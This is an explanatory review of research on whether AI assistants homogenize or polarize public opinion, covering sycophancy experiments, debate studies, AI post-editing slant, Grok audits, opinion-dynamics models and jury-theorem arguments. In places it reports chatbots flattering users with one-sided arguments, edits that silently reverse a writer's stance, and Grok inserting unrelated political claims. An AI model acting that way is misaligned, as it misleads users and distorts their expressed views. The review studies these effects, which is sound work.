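Cues and arguments may also affect the spread of opinions differently. Someone who treats an assistant's position as a cue moves toward that position, so people far from it move furthest and opinions converge. A new argument can push everyone in the same direction by a similar amount, including people who already agreed. If assistants persuade mostly through arguments, they could shift the average opinion a lot while barely narrowing the spread.

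### Advice that brought opposite sides closer

The best evidence for convergence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Most were standard problems from economics, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. One was about support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

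Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Using it still narrowed the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the roughly 1.03 that separated them without a chatbot. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without any chatbot.

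These results surprised other researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The survey's questions about sycophancy may have encouraged that answer.

The convergence seems to come from the information the chatbot provides. The gap shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, but longer conversations didn't narrow it more. On questions with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking with the ordinary chatbot.

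Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people expect some flattery and discount it. A user who knows that a chatbot agrees with nearly everyone can ignore routine agreement and pay attention to the rest of what it says. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this idea, although frequent users may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, audits that measure how much chatbots tailor answers to the user's views will overstate how much that tailoring slows convergence.

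However, the gap between people with opposite leanings can shrink without opinions overall becoming more alike. Suppose one in ten people on each side swapped opinions with someone on the other side. The gap between the two original groups would shrink by a fifth, but the overall distribution of opinions would stay exactly the same. If the gap instead shrank by the same amount while opinions within each group stayed as varied as before, the standard deviation across everyone would fall by about 5%. The reported gap is consistent with either case, so the result may be compatible with the lack of convergence in *DeliberationBench*.

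The subject matter differs too. Most of these decisions were unfamiliar puzzles with no party positions, and people had formed their leanings only moments earlier. The effect was about the same size for subjective and objective questions, and for moral and other questions, so it isn't limited to problems with a right answer. But Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may confirm people's views more strongly on subjects tied to their identity.

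### When the assistant does the moving

A conversation can also end in closer agreement because the assistant changes its position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people to consider everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some debated GPT-4o, which was told to start by opposing their view. The others read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. The researchers measured positions on a 5-point scale and asked the model for its rating at the end of the debate.

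The model's position moved by an average of 1.2 points. People who debated it moved only 0.12 points more than those who read the statement, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model had personal information about the user, it moved nearly 1.5 points, while people still moved about as much as the readers. The distance between person and model roughly halved in both cases, mostly because the model moved.

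If a supporter and an opponent of GPS tracking each debate it with an assistant, each finishes closer to the assistant, but the two can remain as far apart as they were. The assistant's answers also become more tailored to the user as the conversation goes on. Users may not notice that the gap between them and the assistant has narrowed, since participants greatly underestimated how much it had.

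GPT-4o is an old model, and a model that concedes points in a debate may still give the next user its original answer. The average changes also measure how far people moved but not in which direction. A separate breakdown shows that the gap narrowed mainly because the person moved toward the model in 36 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the model moved toward the person in 89.

Chatbots that encourage the user's view can make it stronger. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. According to Conlon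 and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. This matches the finding by Aldahoul and colleagues that natural conversations about familiar issues did not change opinions.

Attitudes can become more extreme without becoming more varied. If people on both sides of an issue move away from the middle, their attitudes become more varied. But on a proposal that nearly everyone supports, people can all become more enthusiastic without moving apart.

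Whether future assistants will be more sycophantic depends partly on what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like the amount of agreement they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, and all of them raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, but this imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024.

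### More polarized positions, milder feelings

People may also express more polarized positions while treating each other more politely. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examines 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. It scores each comment by whether its phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

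After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic. Polarization grew most among people who posted less often, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI use.

Comments that looked AI-written tended to echo the post they were answering. They reinforced shared views when people replied to their own side and softened disagreement when people replied to the other side. The first effect was stronger, so the forum became more polarized. The AI's output seems to have reflected the text it was given more than the user's opinions.

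The evidence that AI caused the change is indirect. The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as length and predictable wording. Using their main cutoff, they labeled 30% of comments as AI-assisted, even though most of the months they studied were before ChatGPT's launch. The overall shift doesn't depend on that cutoff, and the researchers found no similar shift when they tested earlier dates as if they were the launch date. But an election took place three weeks before the launch, and the data cover only ChatGPT's first three months. The researchers also stress that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what those people believed.

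People's feelings toward political parties can soften without any change in their positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants then rated their feelings toward both parties and estimated how much each party's supporters would agree with their position.

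Kim and colleagues found that a chatbot that posed as a political opponent but agreed with participants made them feel warmer toward the other party. Compared with an agreeable chatbot from their own party, it also reduced the gap they perceived between the parties' views on the issue by 9.6 points, from a starting average of 49.5. There was no detectable change in participants' own positions. If asked whether Americans were coming to agree, they might therefore have reported a convergence that hadn't happened. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least a month later.

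### Similar wording is not similar belief

The evidence that AI makes writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes opinions more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, reports that Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays become more similar in complexity when language models polish them. It also reports that college admission essays written entirely by models resemble each other closely in wording and meaning, and that AI suggestions have made texts by Indian and American writers more alike.

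The effect extends beyond style to ideas. In the creative tasks that the review describes, people who had help from ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. However, people can use a suggestion for a story without believing anything new.

Wording is a poor guide to belief. In one of the review's examples, an author's political affiliation is harder to identify after a model has polished the text, because the polishing removes clues to the author's politics without changing them. Suppose two neighbors ask an assistant to tidy up their letters about a water bond, one for it and one against. Both letters may acknowledge "valid concerns on both sides" in the same calm tone, but the neighbors will still vote on opposite sides. The Reddit results suggest that comments can even become uniformly milder while the two sides move apart.

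Sourati and colleagues note that people increasingly use AI to write their answers to open-ended survey questions. Researchers who measure opinions from those answers could find convergence that came entirely from the writing tool.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in auto-complete experiments that writing with AI can change people's beliefs. Their tool's suggestions favored one side, so the experiments show that slanted content can shift attitudes, but they don't show that shared wording makes people agree.

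To link uniform writing to uniform opinions, researchers would need to measure both in the same people. They could randomly assign some people to write about political issues with an assistant and others to write without one. Everyone would rate their opinions on fixed scales before and after writing, with no AI help. Researchers would also have to vary the assistant's style and its political content separately. If a uniform style with no political slant made both the texts and the opinions more alike, wording would be a plausible cause. If only slanted suggestions did so, the content would be responsible.

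The opinions would also have to stay closer together after people stopped using the tool. Sourati and colleagues point out that there are no long-term studies of how sustained reliance on AI for writing and reasoning affects thought. So even a clear link within one session would not show whether the effect builds up or fades.

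## How large could the effect on a whole population become?

An assistant's direct effect on average opinion is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves each of them. This effect is small on plausible figures. But people also influence one another, so AI tools that edit or explain people's messages with a consistent slant could shift opinion by more than the slant in any one message.

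### Reach times effect

The table combines the low and high survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information (8% and 40%) with two effects from the eight-week field experiment. The effects were 0.034 SDs for an assistant that quietly argued one side and 0.36 SDs for a single openly persuasive conversation. The results illustrate possible effects and are not forecasts.

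| Reach | Effect per person (SDs) | Shift in average opinion (SDs) | Left after a month | Left after 5 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 8% | 0.36 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.020 |

If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, the immediate shifts would move about 0.5%, 1% and 6% of people from one side to the other, and even the smallest of these could decide a very close vote.

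The last two columns assume that 40% of the effect remains after a month and 14% after five to ten months. The 40% is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in the *Levers* experiments. The 14% comes from a follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

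These figures suggest that the fading slows down. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months. A small part of the effect may therefore last, and repeated conversations could add to it. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month for a year, and each has the same initial effect. If 40% of that effect remains after one month and 14% from the second month on, the total just after the twelfth conversation is 1 + 0.4 + (10 × 0.14) = 2.8 times the effect of one. But each conversation would probably add less than the one before, and the field experiment found no sign that its assistant's influence built up.

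These numbers are poor forecasts for an ordinary assistant, mainly because both effects come from AI that researchers had told to persuade people. When Aldahoul and colleagues let models chat naturally about familiar issues, opinions did not move, so the population shift would be zero however many people used the assistant. For obscure subjects, Shu and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 SDs from plain AI summaries, which would give a population shift of 0.011 to 0.056 SDs, though the evidence for the 0.14 figure is fragile.

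Another problem is that the AI in the field experiment argued against each person's own view, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions. Using the results to predict an average shift assumes that an AI pushing everyone the same way would move each person as far. That assumption is probably wrong, because the people who moved furthest in the *Levers* experiments were those who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

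The 0.034 SD effect is also an intent-to-treat estimate, so it already averages in people who had little or no exposure to the slant. Multiplying it by the share of people who ask AI about elections partly counts that lack of exposure twice. A better measure of reach would be the share of the public who regularly use the slanted assistant for anything.

These average shifts do not imply that opinions become more alike. If a random 40% of people moved 0.36 SDs in the same direction and the rest did not move, the population's SD would rise by about 1.5%, because the two groups' average opinions would now differ. The spread falls only if the assistant moves people toward a common position. In the source-following model with w = 0.1, an assistant at the average opinion would cut the SD by about 4% if a random 40% of people asked it, and by 0.8% if a random 8% did.

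### How opinions pass from person to person

Someone who has never used an assistant may still hear its arguments from a friend. The standard model of this influence has people repeatedly average their own opinions with those of the people around them. In its simplest form, any well-connected group ends in complete agreement, which real societies do not. Robert Abelson, who studied such models in the 1960s, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split.

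Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered an answer that is now widely used. People keep returning to the opinion they started with, however long they talk. In each round,

new opinion = L × starting opinion + (1 − L) × average of the opinions heard.

L is stubbornness, the weight people keep on their starting opinion. With L = 1 nobody is influenced, and with L = 0 the group moves toward agreement. In between, people draw closer but still disagree. Friedkin (2015) shows in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology* that this simple rule can even produce lasting camps.

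Suppose two equal groups start at 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Everyone has L = 0.3 and gets 90% of their influence from their own group. After one round, the groups are at 0.328 and 0.672. They keep moving closer in shrinking steps and settle at about 0.364 and 0.636.

According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have supported the model in small and medium-sized groups. Applying it to a country requires much more extrapolation, because nobody has measured L or the pattern of influence for a whole electorate.

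In the model, discussion doesn't change the average opinion if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. For the reach calculations, this means that if conversations with AI raise people's starting opinions by an average of 0.144 SDs, the average will still be 0.144 SDs higher after any amount of discussion. AI users pull their friends toward their new view by the same total amount as their friends pull them back.

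The effect would be larger if AI users had more influence than other people. Friedkin measures each person's influence by how much their starting opinion affects everyone's final opinions. If the 8% of people reached had twice the average influence, the shift would grow from 0.029 to 0.058 SDs. This is possible, since people who talk to chatbots about politics are probably more politically engaged than most, and their friends may look to them for advice.

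The size of the effect also depends on whether a conversation changes someone's starting opinion or only their current one. If it changes only the current one, people drift back. With L = 0.3, 70% of the average shift remains after one round of discussion and 49% after two. The rapid fading in the persuasion experiments suggests that conversations mostly change current opinions.

### AI that edits or explains what people say

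The basic model therefore does not amplify the effect of a single conversation with AI. Amplification becomes possible when AI repeatedly changes the messages people exchange, as in the case Tsirtsis and colleagues study. LinkedIn offered a tool for improving users' posts, and X has a button that prompts Grok to explain a post. People can use either feature without asking an assistant for a political opinion.

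Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested whether AI editing changes the opinion in a text. They asked nine models to edit human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the original and edited versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). All nine models introduced a slant, usually in favor of the topic, with atheism as the main exception.

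Some edits reversed the writer's position. The table shows how often this happened with two of the models, Google's Gemma 3 (12B) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | GPT: against to in favor | GPT: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (posts) | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
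| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

In one case, the edit turned a post with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax into an earnest warning about Arctic ice. Few people would publish an edit that contradicted them, so the main analysis left these reversals out. It still found a slant among the edits that kept the writer's side, which writers are more likely to publish without noticing the change.

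The size of the slant is less certain than its direction. The classifiers judged about 87% of the human posts correctly, and some of their scores are poor measures of real opinions. In one post, someone joked that they had been asked so often whether they would become a vicar that it might come true. The AI's version asked for prayers, and the classifiers scored this as a clear move against atheism. The tests also involved no users, so they don't show how many people would accept the edits or how readers would respond.

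The slant in the models' edits correlated only loosely (0.41) with the opinions they gave when asked directly. For example, their answers were favorable to atheism, but their edits tended to slant posts against it. An audit that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss the slant in its editing.

### Grok's explanations on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited X's "Explain this post" feature. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and sent each to Grok five times, using X's published instructions. Grok gave three points of context each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim by which side it favored.

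For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The estimated difference in support between pro-life and pro-choice posts was 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the instruction for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary," the pro-life slant was no longer statistically significant. So a company can change the slant of explanations for every reader by adding or removing one sentence.

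The audit covers one topic, its posts date from 2016, and it used Grok through a developer interface, which may not behave exactly like the feature on X. But Grok also supported posts on both sides far more often than it opposed them. This matters for homogenization because explanations like these may reinforce whatever people are already reading, even if the explanations favor one side overall.

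### From a small slant to a larger average shift

To see how a slant could build up, Tsirtsis and colleagues add AI to the model of Friedkin and Johnsen. The AI keeps a share m of the opinion in each message and takes the rest from its neutral point, n, which is the one opinion it leaves unchanged. A message from someone with opinion x then reads as

mx + (1 − m)n.

With m = 0.9 and n = 0.7, a post by someone whose opinion is 0.5 reads as 0.52. If 0.5 is also the average opinion, the AI moves the average message by 0.02 before anyone has reacted. This shift is its one-off bias, B.

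Readers then shift slightly toward what they read, and the AI edits their own posts in turn. Let S be the final shift in average opinion. The average message has moved by mS + B, because a share m of the shift in opinion survives editing and the AI adds its bias on top. If everyone has the same L and influence is balanced, readers give these messages a weight of 1 − L, so

S = (1 − L)(mS + B).

Solving for S gives

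S = B × (1 − L) / [L + (1 − L)(1 − m)].

Whether a social network amplifies or dampens the slant depends on how stubborn people are (L). With m = 0.9 and L = 0.3, the final shift is 1.89 times the one-off bias, so a bias of 0.02 becomes a shift of 0.038. With L = 0.6, the shift is 0.625 times the bias, or 0.0125. At m = 0.9, the network amplifies the slant only if L is below about 0.47, which seems more plausible for an unfamiliar ballot measure than for abortion.

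Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users. In the simulation, a fixed share of users had Gemma edit every post, with the slants measured in the editing tests. The final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when people were less stubborn and when opinion was almost evenly split, with the AI favoring the minority side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

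The figure of 8.9 is the top of the range, and because it is a ratio, a tiny bias multiplied by it can still be a small shift. In the formula above, amplification that large would require L to be about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give their starting opinion almost no weight. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the simulated networks, because their influence is less balanced and their pattern of editing is more complicated. Still, it suggests that amplification of about twofold is a better guide for moderately stubborn people.

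### Whether the groups draw closer

Those results concern the average. The earlier example of two groups shows what happens to the spread. The groups start 0.4 apart, with L = 0.3 and 90% of influence coming from people's own group. D is the final gap between them.

Each person hears a mix of 90% from one group and 10% from the other, so the gap between what the two groups hear is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the gap between their opinions. Without AI,

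D = (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.8 × D) = 0.12 + 0.56D,

which gives D = 0.12/0.44 = 0.273.

Now let AI edit every message with m = 0.9 and the same neutral point for everyone. The gap between the two groups' messages shrinks to 0.9D, so

D = 0.12 + (0.56 × 0.9D),

which gives D = 0.12/0.496 = 0.242.

Finally, suppose the AI tailors its neutral point to the writer's group, and the two neutral points are 0.4 apart. Editing still shrinks the original gap to 0.9D, but it adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 between the groups' messages. Then

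D = 0.12 + 0.56(0.9D + 0.04),

which gives D = 0.1424/0.496 = 0.287.

An AI that explains posts could instead tailor its neutral point to the reader. In that case, even its explanations of the other group's messages pull the reader toward their own side, and the gap is slightly wider.

| How AI changes the messages | Final gap | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.273 | – |
| Same neutral point for everyone | 0.242 | 11% narrower |
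| Same neutral point, but AI edits only one message in ten | 0.269 | 1% narrower |
| Neutral point follows the writer's group | 0.287 | 5% wider |
| Neutral point follows the reader's group | 0.298 | 9% wider |

The groups start 0.4 apart and end up closer in every row, because people in different groups still talk to each other. Conversation alone closes about a third of the original gap, a much larger change than the AI makes in either direction. Someone who only compared opinions before and after AI editing arrived could credit the AI with convergence that would have happened anyway.

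An AI that tailors its neutral point to each group can still bring the groups closer together. If the neutral point follows the writer's group, this happens as long as the two neutral points are less than 0.273 apart, the gap between the groups without AI. If it follows the reader's group, the two points have to be less than about 0.218 apart. Grok tends to support the post it explains, which resembles the case where the neutral point follows the writer's group, but we can't tell from the audit how far apart its neutral points are.

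As in the source-following model, the position of a shared neutral point affects only the average opinion of the two groups, not the final gap between them. A neutral point at 0.5 leaves the average unchanged and one at 0.7 raises it by 0.038, but the final gap is 0.242 in both cases. An AI with a strong political slant could therefore make opinion as uniform as an AI with none.

### Simulated discussions

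Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements, with language models playing all the people. Each simulated person rated a statement from 1 to 5, heard another person's view and, in most versions, an assistant's, and then rated it again. This went on for seven rounds.

The researchers told the assistant to be neutral, to agree with the user or to disagree. They also varied the information it had about the user: none, the user's answer, or a profile with details such as religion. Their main measure was the difference between the final average rating and the average in discussions without an assistant.

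In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no personal information made a difference of 0.07 points. One that disagreed made a difference of 0.12 points without personal information and 0.21 points with it. An agreeable assistant also had more effect when it had this information. In groups of similar people, the neutral assistant's effect rose to 0.12 points, perhaps because nobody else was offering a different view.

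These are small differences on a 5-point scale, and some may be noise. The measure doesn't include direction, so random variation between two sets of discussions also counts as an effect. For the same reason, it can't show whether people became more moderate or more alike. Grisold and Schneider propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a neutral assistant softens extreme views in groups of similar people.

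The effect of profiles is also doubtful for real people. Language models playing a role may respond too strongly to arguments that mention their assigned religion or politics. In the *Levers* experiments with human participants, personal information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

An experiment with real people offers preliminary evidence of convergence. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks made up of humans, AI agents or both. The mixed network ended with the least polarization and the most agreement between neighbors. However, the AI agents took part as members with opinions of their own, rather than answering questions or editing posts. In the AI-only networks, the wording of the agents' instructions also seemed to affect how polarized they became.

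### Where the models could go wrong

**Stubbornness.** The worked example gives everyone the same fixed stubbornness, L. If L were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the AI with a shared neutral point would narrow the final gap by about 4% instead of 11%. Stubbornness may also change as people talk. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a version in which people become less stubborn when they hear views further from their own, and use AI less when their opinions are strong. Average opinion moved less toward the AI's side when stubbornness was more flexible. It moved further when AI use fell more steeply among people with strong opinions, even though this meant less AI use overall. So the effect may depend on who uses the AI as well as how many people do.

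People might also ignore views that are too far from their own, as some models assume. Friedkin contrasts these with models based on stubbornness. If people do ignore distant views, even light editing could have a large effect. Suppose someone at 0.3 ignores any opinion more than 0.39 away. A post from someone at 0.7 has no influence on them, but if AI softens it to 0.68, it does. The AI would then narrow the gap by exposing people to views they would otherwise ignore, and the earlier calculations would understate its effect.

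In the simulations, people who adopt AI let it edit every post from then on. Real use is less consistent, and companies withdraw features, as LinkedIn did in 2026 when it dropped its post-improvement tool after more than two years. In the example with L = 0.3 and a neutral point of 0.7, the average shift falls from 0.038 to less than 0.005 if AI edits a random tenth of messages.

*Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that influence in the Friedkin-Johnsen model always draws connected people together. The model therefore leaves out backlash, in which people move away from a message because they dislike its source. Zaller's account of public opinion, however, suggests that attentive people often resist messages from the other side.

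An AI company that pushed harder for a larger effect would probably provoke more resistance. In 2025, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and people quickly noticed. Velez and colleagues found that people saw an openly persuasive chatbot as 1.28 SDs more biased than one discussing an unrelated topic. When they scored replies to the same messages with a model that predicts what users like, quiet replies scored 0.41 SDs higher than openly persuasive ones.

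An assistant can seem biased without driving people the other way, and the open conversations still persuaded people on average. Labels saying that AI wrote a message haven't caused a backlash either. But outside an experiment, people can also hear partisan attacks on an assistant or switch to a rival. If a quarter of the people reached moved away from the AI's position by as much as the others moved toward it, the largest average shift in the first table would halve, from 0.144 to 0.072 SDs. If most of that quarter had already opposed the AI's position, the two sides would also end up further apart than if everyone had moved the same way.

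## Would convergence on an assistant's views be harmful?

Convergence on an assistant's answers would probably help on factual questions that most people get wrong. It could do harm where people's separate mistakes would otherwise cancel out. Questions of value may have no correct answer, so the concern there is who shapes the shared answer and which views it leaves out.

### The case for convergence

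In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, who was driving her car. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. X users asked Grok, which Musk's company built, and its answer contradicted him. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews sees assistants as a "converging" technology, like network television, and social media as a "diverging" one, like the printing press, which let scholars compare texts that contradicted each other.

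The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). As Hvylya summarizes it, social media helped populists by spreading views that established institutions had kept out, and language models shift influence back toward experts.

Part of the explanation is commercial. Social media companies earn money from attention, whether or not the posts are true. AI companies want to sell their models to businesses, and Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) points out that law firms won't pay for inaccurate summaries of case law. AI companies also train them on much the same text, so Matthews expects their models' answers to agree.

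Williams adds that chatbots explain things more patiently than human experts do. Someone who doubts that vaccines are safe can raise one objection after another without meeting irritation or contempt. Eric Levitz, who wrote the Vox article, notes that people can also concede a point to a chatbot in private without losing face. In a 2024 study that Levitz cites, believers in conspiracy theories changed their views after debating them with a chatbot, and the changes lasted.

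The commercial argument for accuracy is strongest where customers can check the answers. A law firm will notice an invented court case, but voters rarely find out when a political answer is wrong. Accuracy may still carry over from business to politics, since Levitz thinks it is hard to bias a model's political answers without making it less useful for work. But he also warns that a company losing the business market could turn to flattering consumers instead.

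The benefit also depends on what chatbots replace. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, applies the argument to people who use chatbots instead of scrolling through a feed. Williams claims only an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to voters' preferences would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in media. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more skeptical and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits. If so, convergence would do little good or harm.

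### Shared mistakes in the network era

Levitz's main historical objection is that the consensus of the network era also protected officials when they were wrong. The networks relied heavily on politicians, military officials and credentialed experts, which helped the public agree on basic facts but, Levitz writes, also helped the government wage "a barbaric war in the name of lies". Zaller's account of early support for the Vietnam War fits this criticism.

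If experts make an honest mistake and assistants that follow expert consensus all repeat it, fewer people will be able to notice. Matthews concedes that television produced a "limited and slanted" consensus, and Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", according to Hvylya.

Unlike a newscaster's viewers, however, an assistant's users can ask for its evidence or for the best case against its answer. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to reduce experts' power over the public. Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and used his credentials to dismiss critics. A chatbot could help people challenge an expert like Raoult, but it would help less against a mistake that most experts share.

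### Why shared errors matter

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in larger groups and almost always right in very large ones. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives an example in which each voter is right 51% of the time. Among 250 such voters, the majority is right 62% of the time, and among 10,000 it is right 98% of the time.

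The independence condition is hard to meet. *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because people rely on the same evidence and ideas. A secret ballot doesn't remove this correlation. An assistant that millions of people consult would be another shared influence.

A standard formula shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n people estimate what a water project will cost, each with the same typical error, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is the variance of one person's estimate multiplied by [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. With independent errors, it would be multiplied by 1/n. The group's average is therefore only as accurate as the average of

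n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent estimates. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, that is 1,000/100.9, or about ten.

| Correlation between people's errors | 1,000 people are worth | 1,000,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding people barely helps once the errors are correlated, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

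The source-following model shows how an assistant could create such a correlation. Suppose 1,000 people start with independent errors, and an assistant gives all of them the same estimate, which is as accurate as one person's. If everyone gives the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.25, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.1. Each person benefits, because combining the two estimates reduces their typical error by about a fifth. But the typical error of the group's average becomes about eight times as large.

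### When following a better source helps

That example probably makes the assistant look worse than it would be, because people's errors are not independent even without an assistant. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the jury theorem with more realistic assumptions, in which large groups judge better than small ones but are still fallible. If people already share a mistake, a source that doesn't share it can improve the group's judgment.

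Estlund shows that voters can follow an opinion leader without their errors becoming correlated. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time and two voters, judging alone, are each right 55% of the time. When the voters defer somewhat to the leader, each agrees with the leader 60% of the time instead of 53%, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right in 36% of cases, as independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). Independence fails if both voters always copy a leader who is sometimes wrong, because they then make the same mistakes.

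This result cannot hold when millions of voters noticeably follow one source. In the example, the correlation between a voter being right and the leader being right is about 0.10. If voters are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with the leader cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 96 voters could follow the leader this closely. If a million voters all had the same correlation with the leader, it could be no higher than 0.001.

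Some correlation is unavoidable with a widely used assistant, and it is worth accepting only if the assistant is more reliable than the group would have been without it, not just more reliable than each user. The table shows how often the majority of a very large electorate would be right if some voters copied an assistant that is right 90% of the time and the rest judged independently.

| How often people are right on their own | Nobody copies | 10% copy | 20% copy |
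|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Almost always | Almost always | 90% |
| 45% | Almost never | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, the independent voters can outvote the assistant when it is wrong, as long as few people copy it. If 10% copy it, 54% of all voters are still right (60% of the other 90%). If 20% copy it, only 48% are right, so the majority is wrong too. If p is the chance that a person is right alone, the majority stays right only while the share of voters copying the assistant is below 1 − 1/(2p), which here is one in six.

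In the bottom row, most people share a misconception, and even a little copying greatly improves the result. The case for convergence is therefore strongest when most people in a community have been misled, for example about vaccine safety. It is weakest when people have each learned different things from experience, such as how a new bus route affects their own streets.

Having several assistants to choose from would help only if they made different mistakes. Matthews expects assistants to agree because they share training text. That shared text also makes them likely to share some errors, so a user who checks one assistant against another may be falsely reassured.

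Opinions can converge without this problem. If each person consulted a different, equally reliable adviser, opinions would also move closer together, but the advisers' errors would largely cancel out.

### Questions with no right answer

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. It can apply to how much a water bond will cost, but not to whether the water is worth the debt. Grundmann argues in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* that scientific facts do not imply specific actions, and that scientists lack the authority to decide what a society should do.

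If people converge on an assistant's values, the vote is a poorer measure of what they would otherwise have wanted, with no compensating gain in accuracy. But people can have good reasons to change their values. Opinions also move closer together in deliberative polls, where participants hear one another's reasons. Convergence is harder to defend when people adopt an assistant's verdict without considering reasons, as they seem to have done when ChatGPT gave them advice on the trolley dilemma without explaining it.

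An assistant's values may also be narrower than the public's. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif et al., 2026) reviews evidence that training on human ratings roughly halved the variety of models' answers, measured by entropy, and moved them further from the range of values people hold. In another study it cites, models simulated the views of 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions that divide the real ones. A user could easily mistake that agreement for expert consensus.

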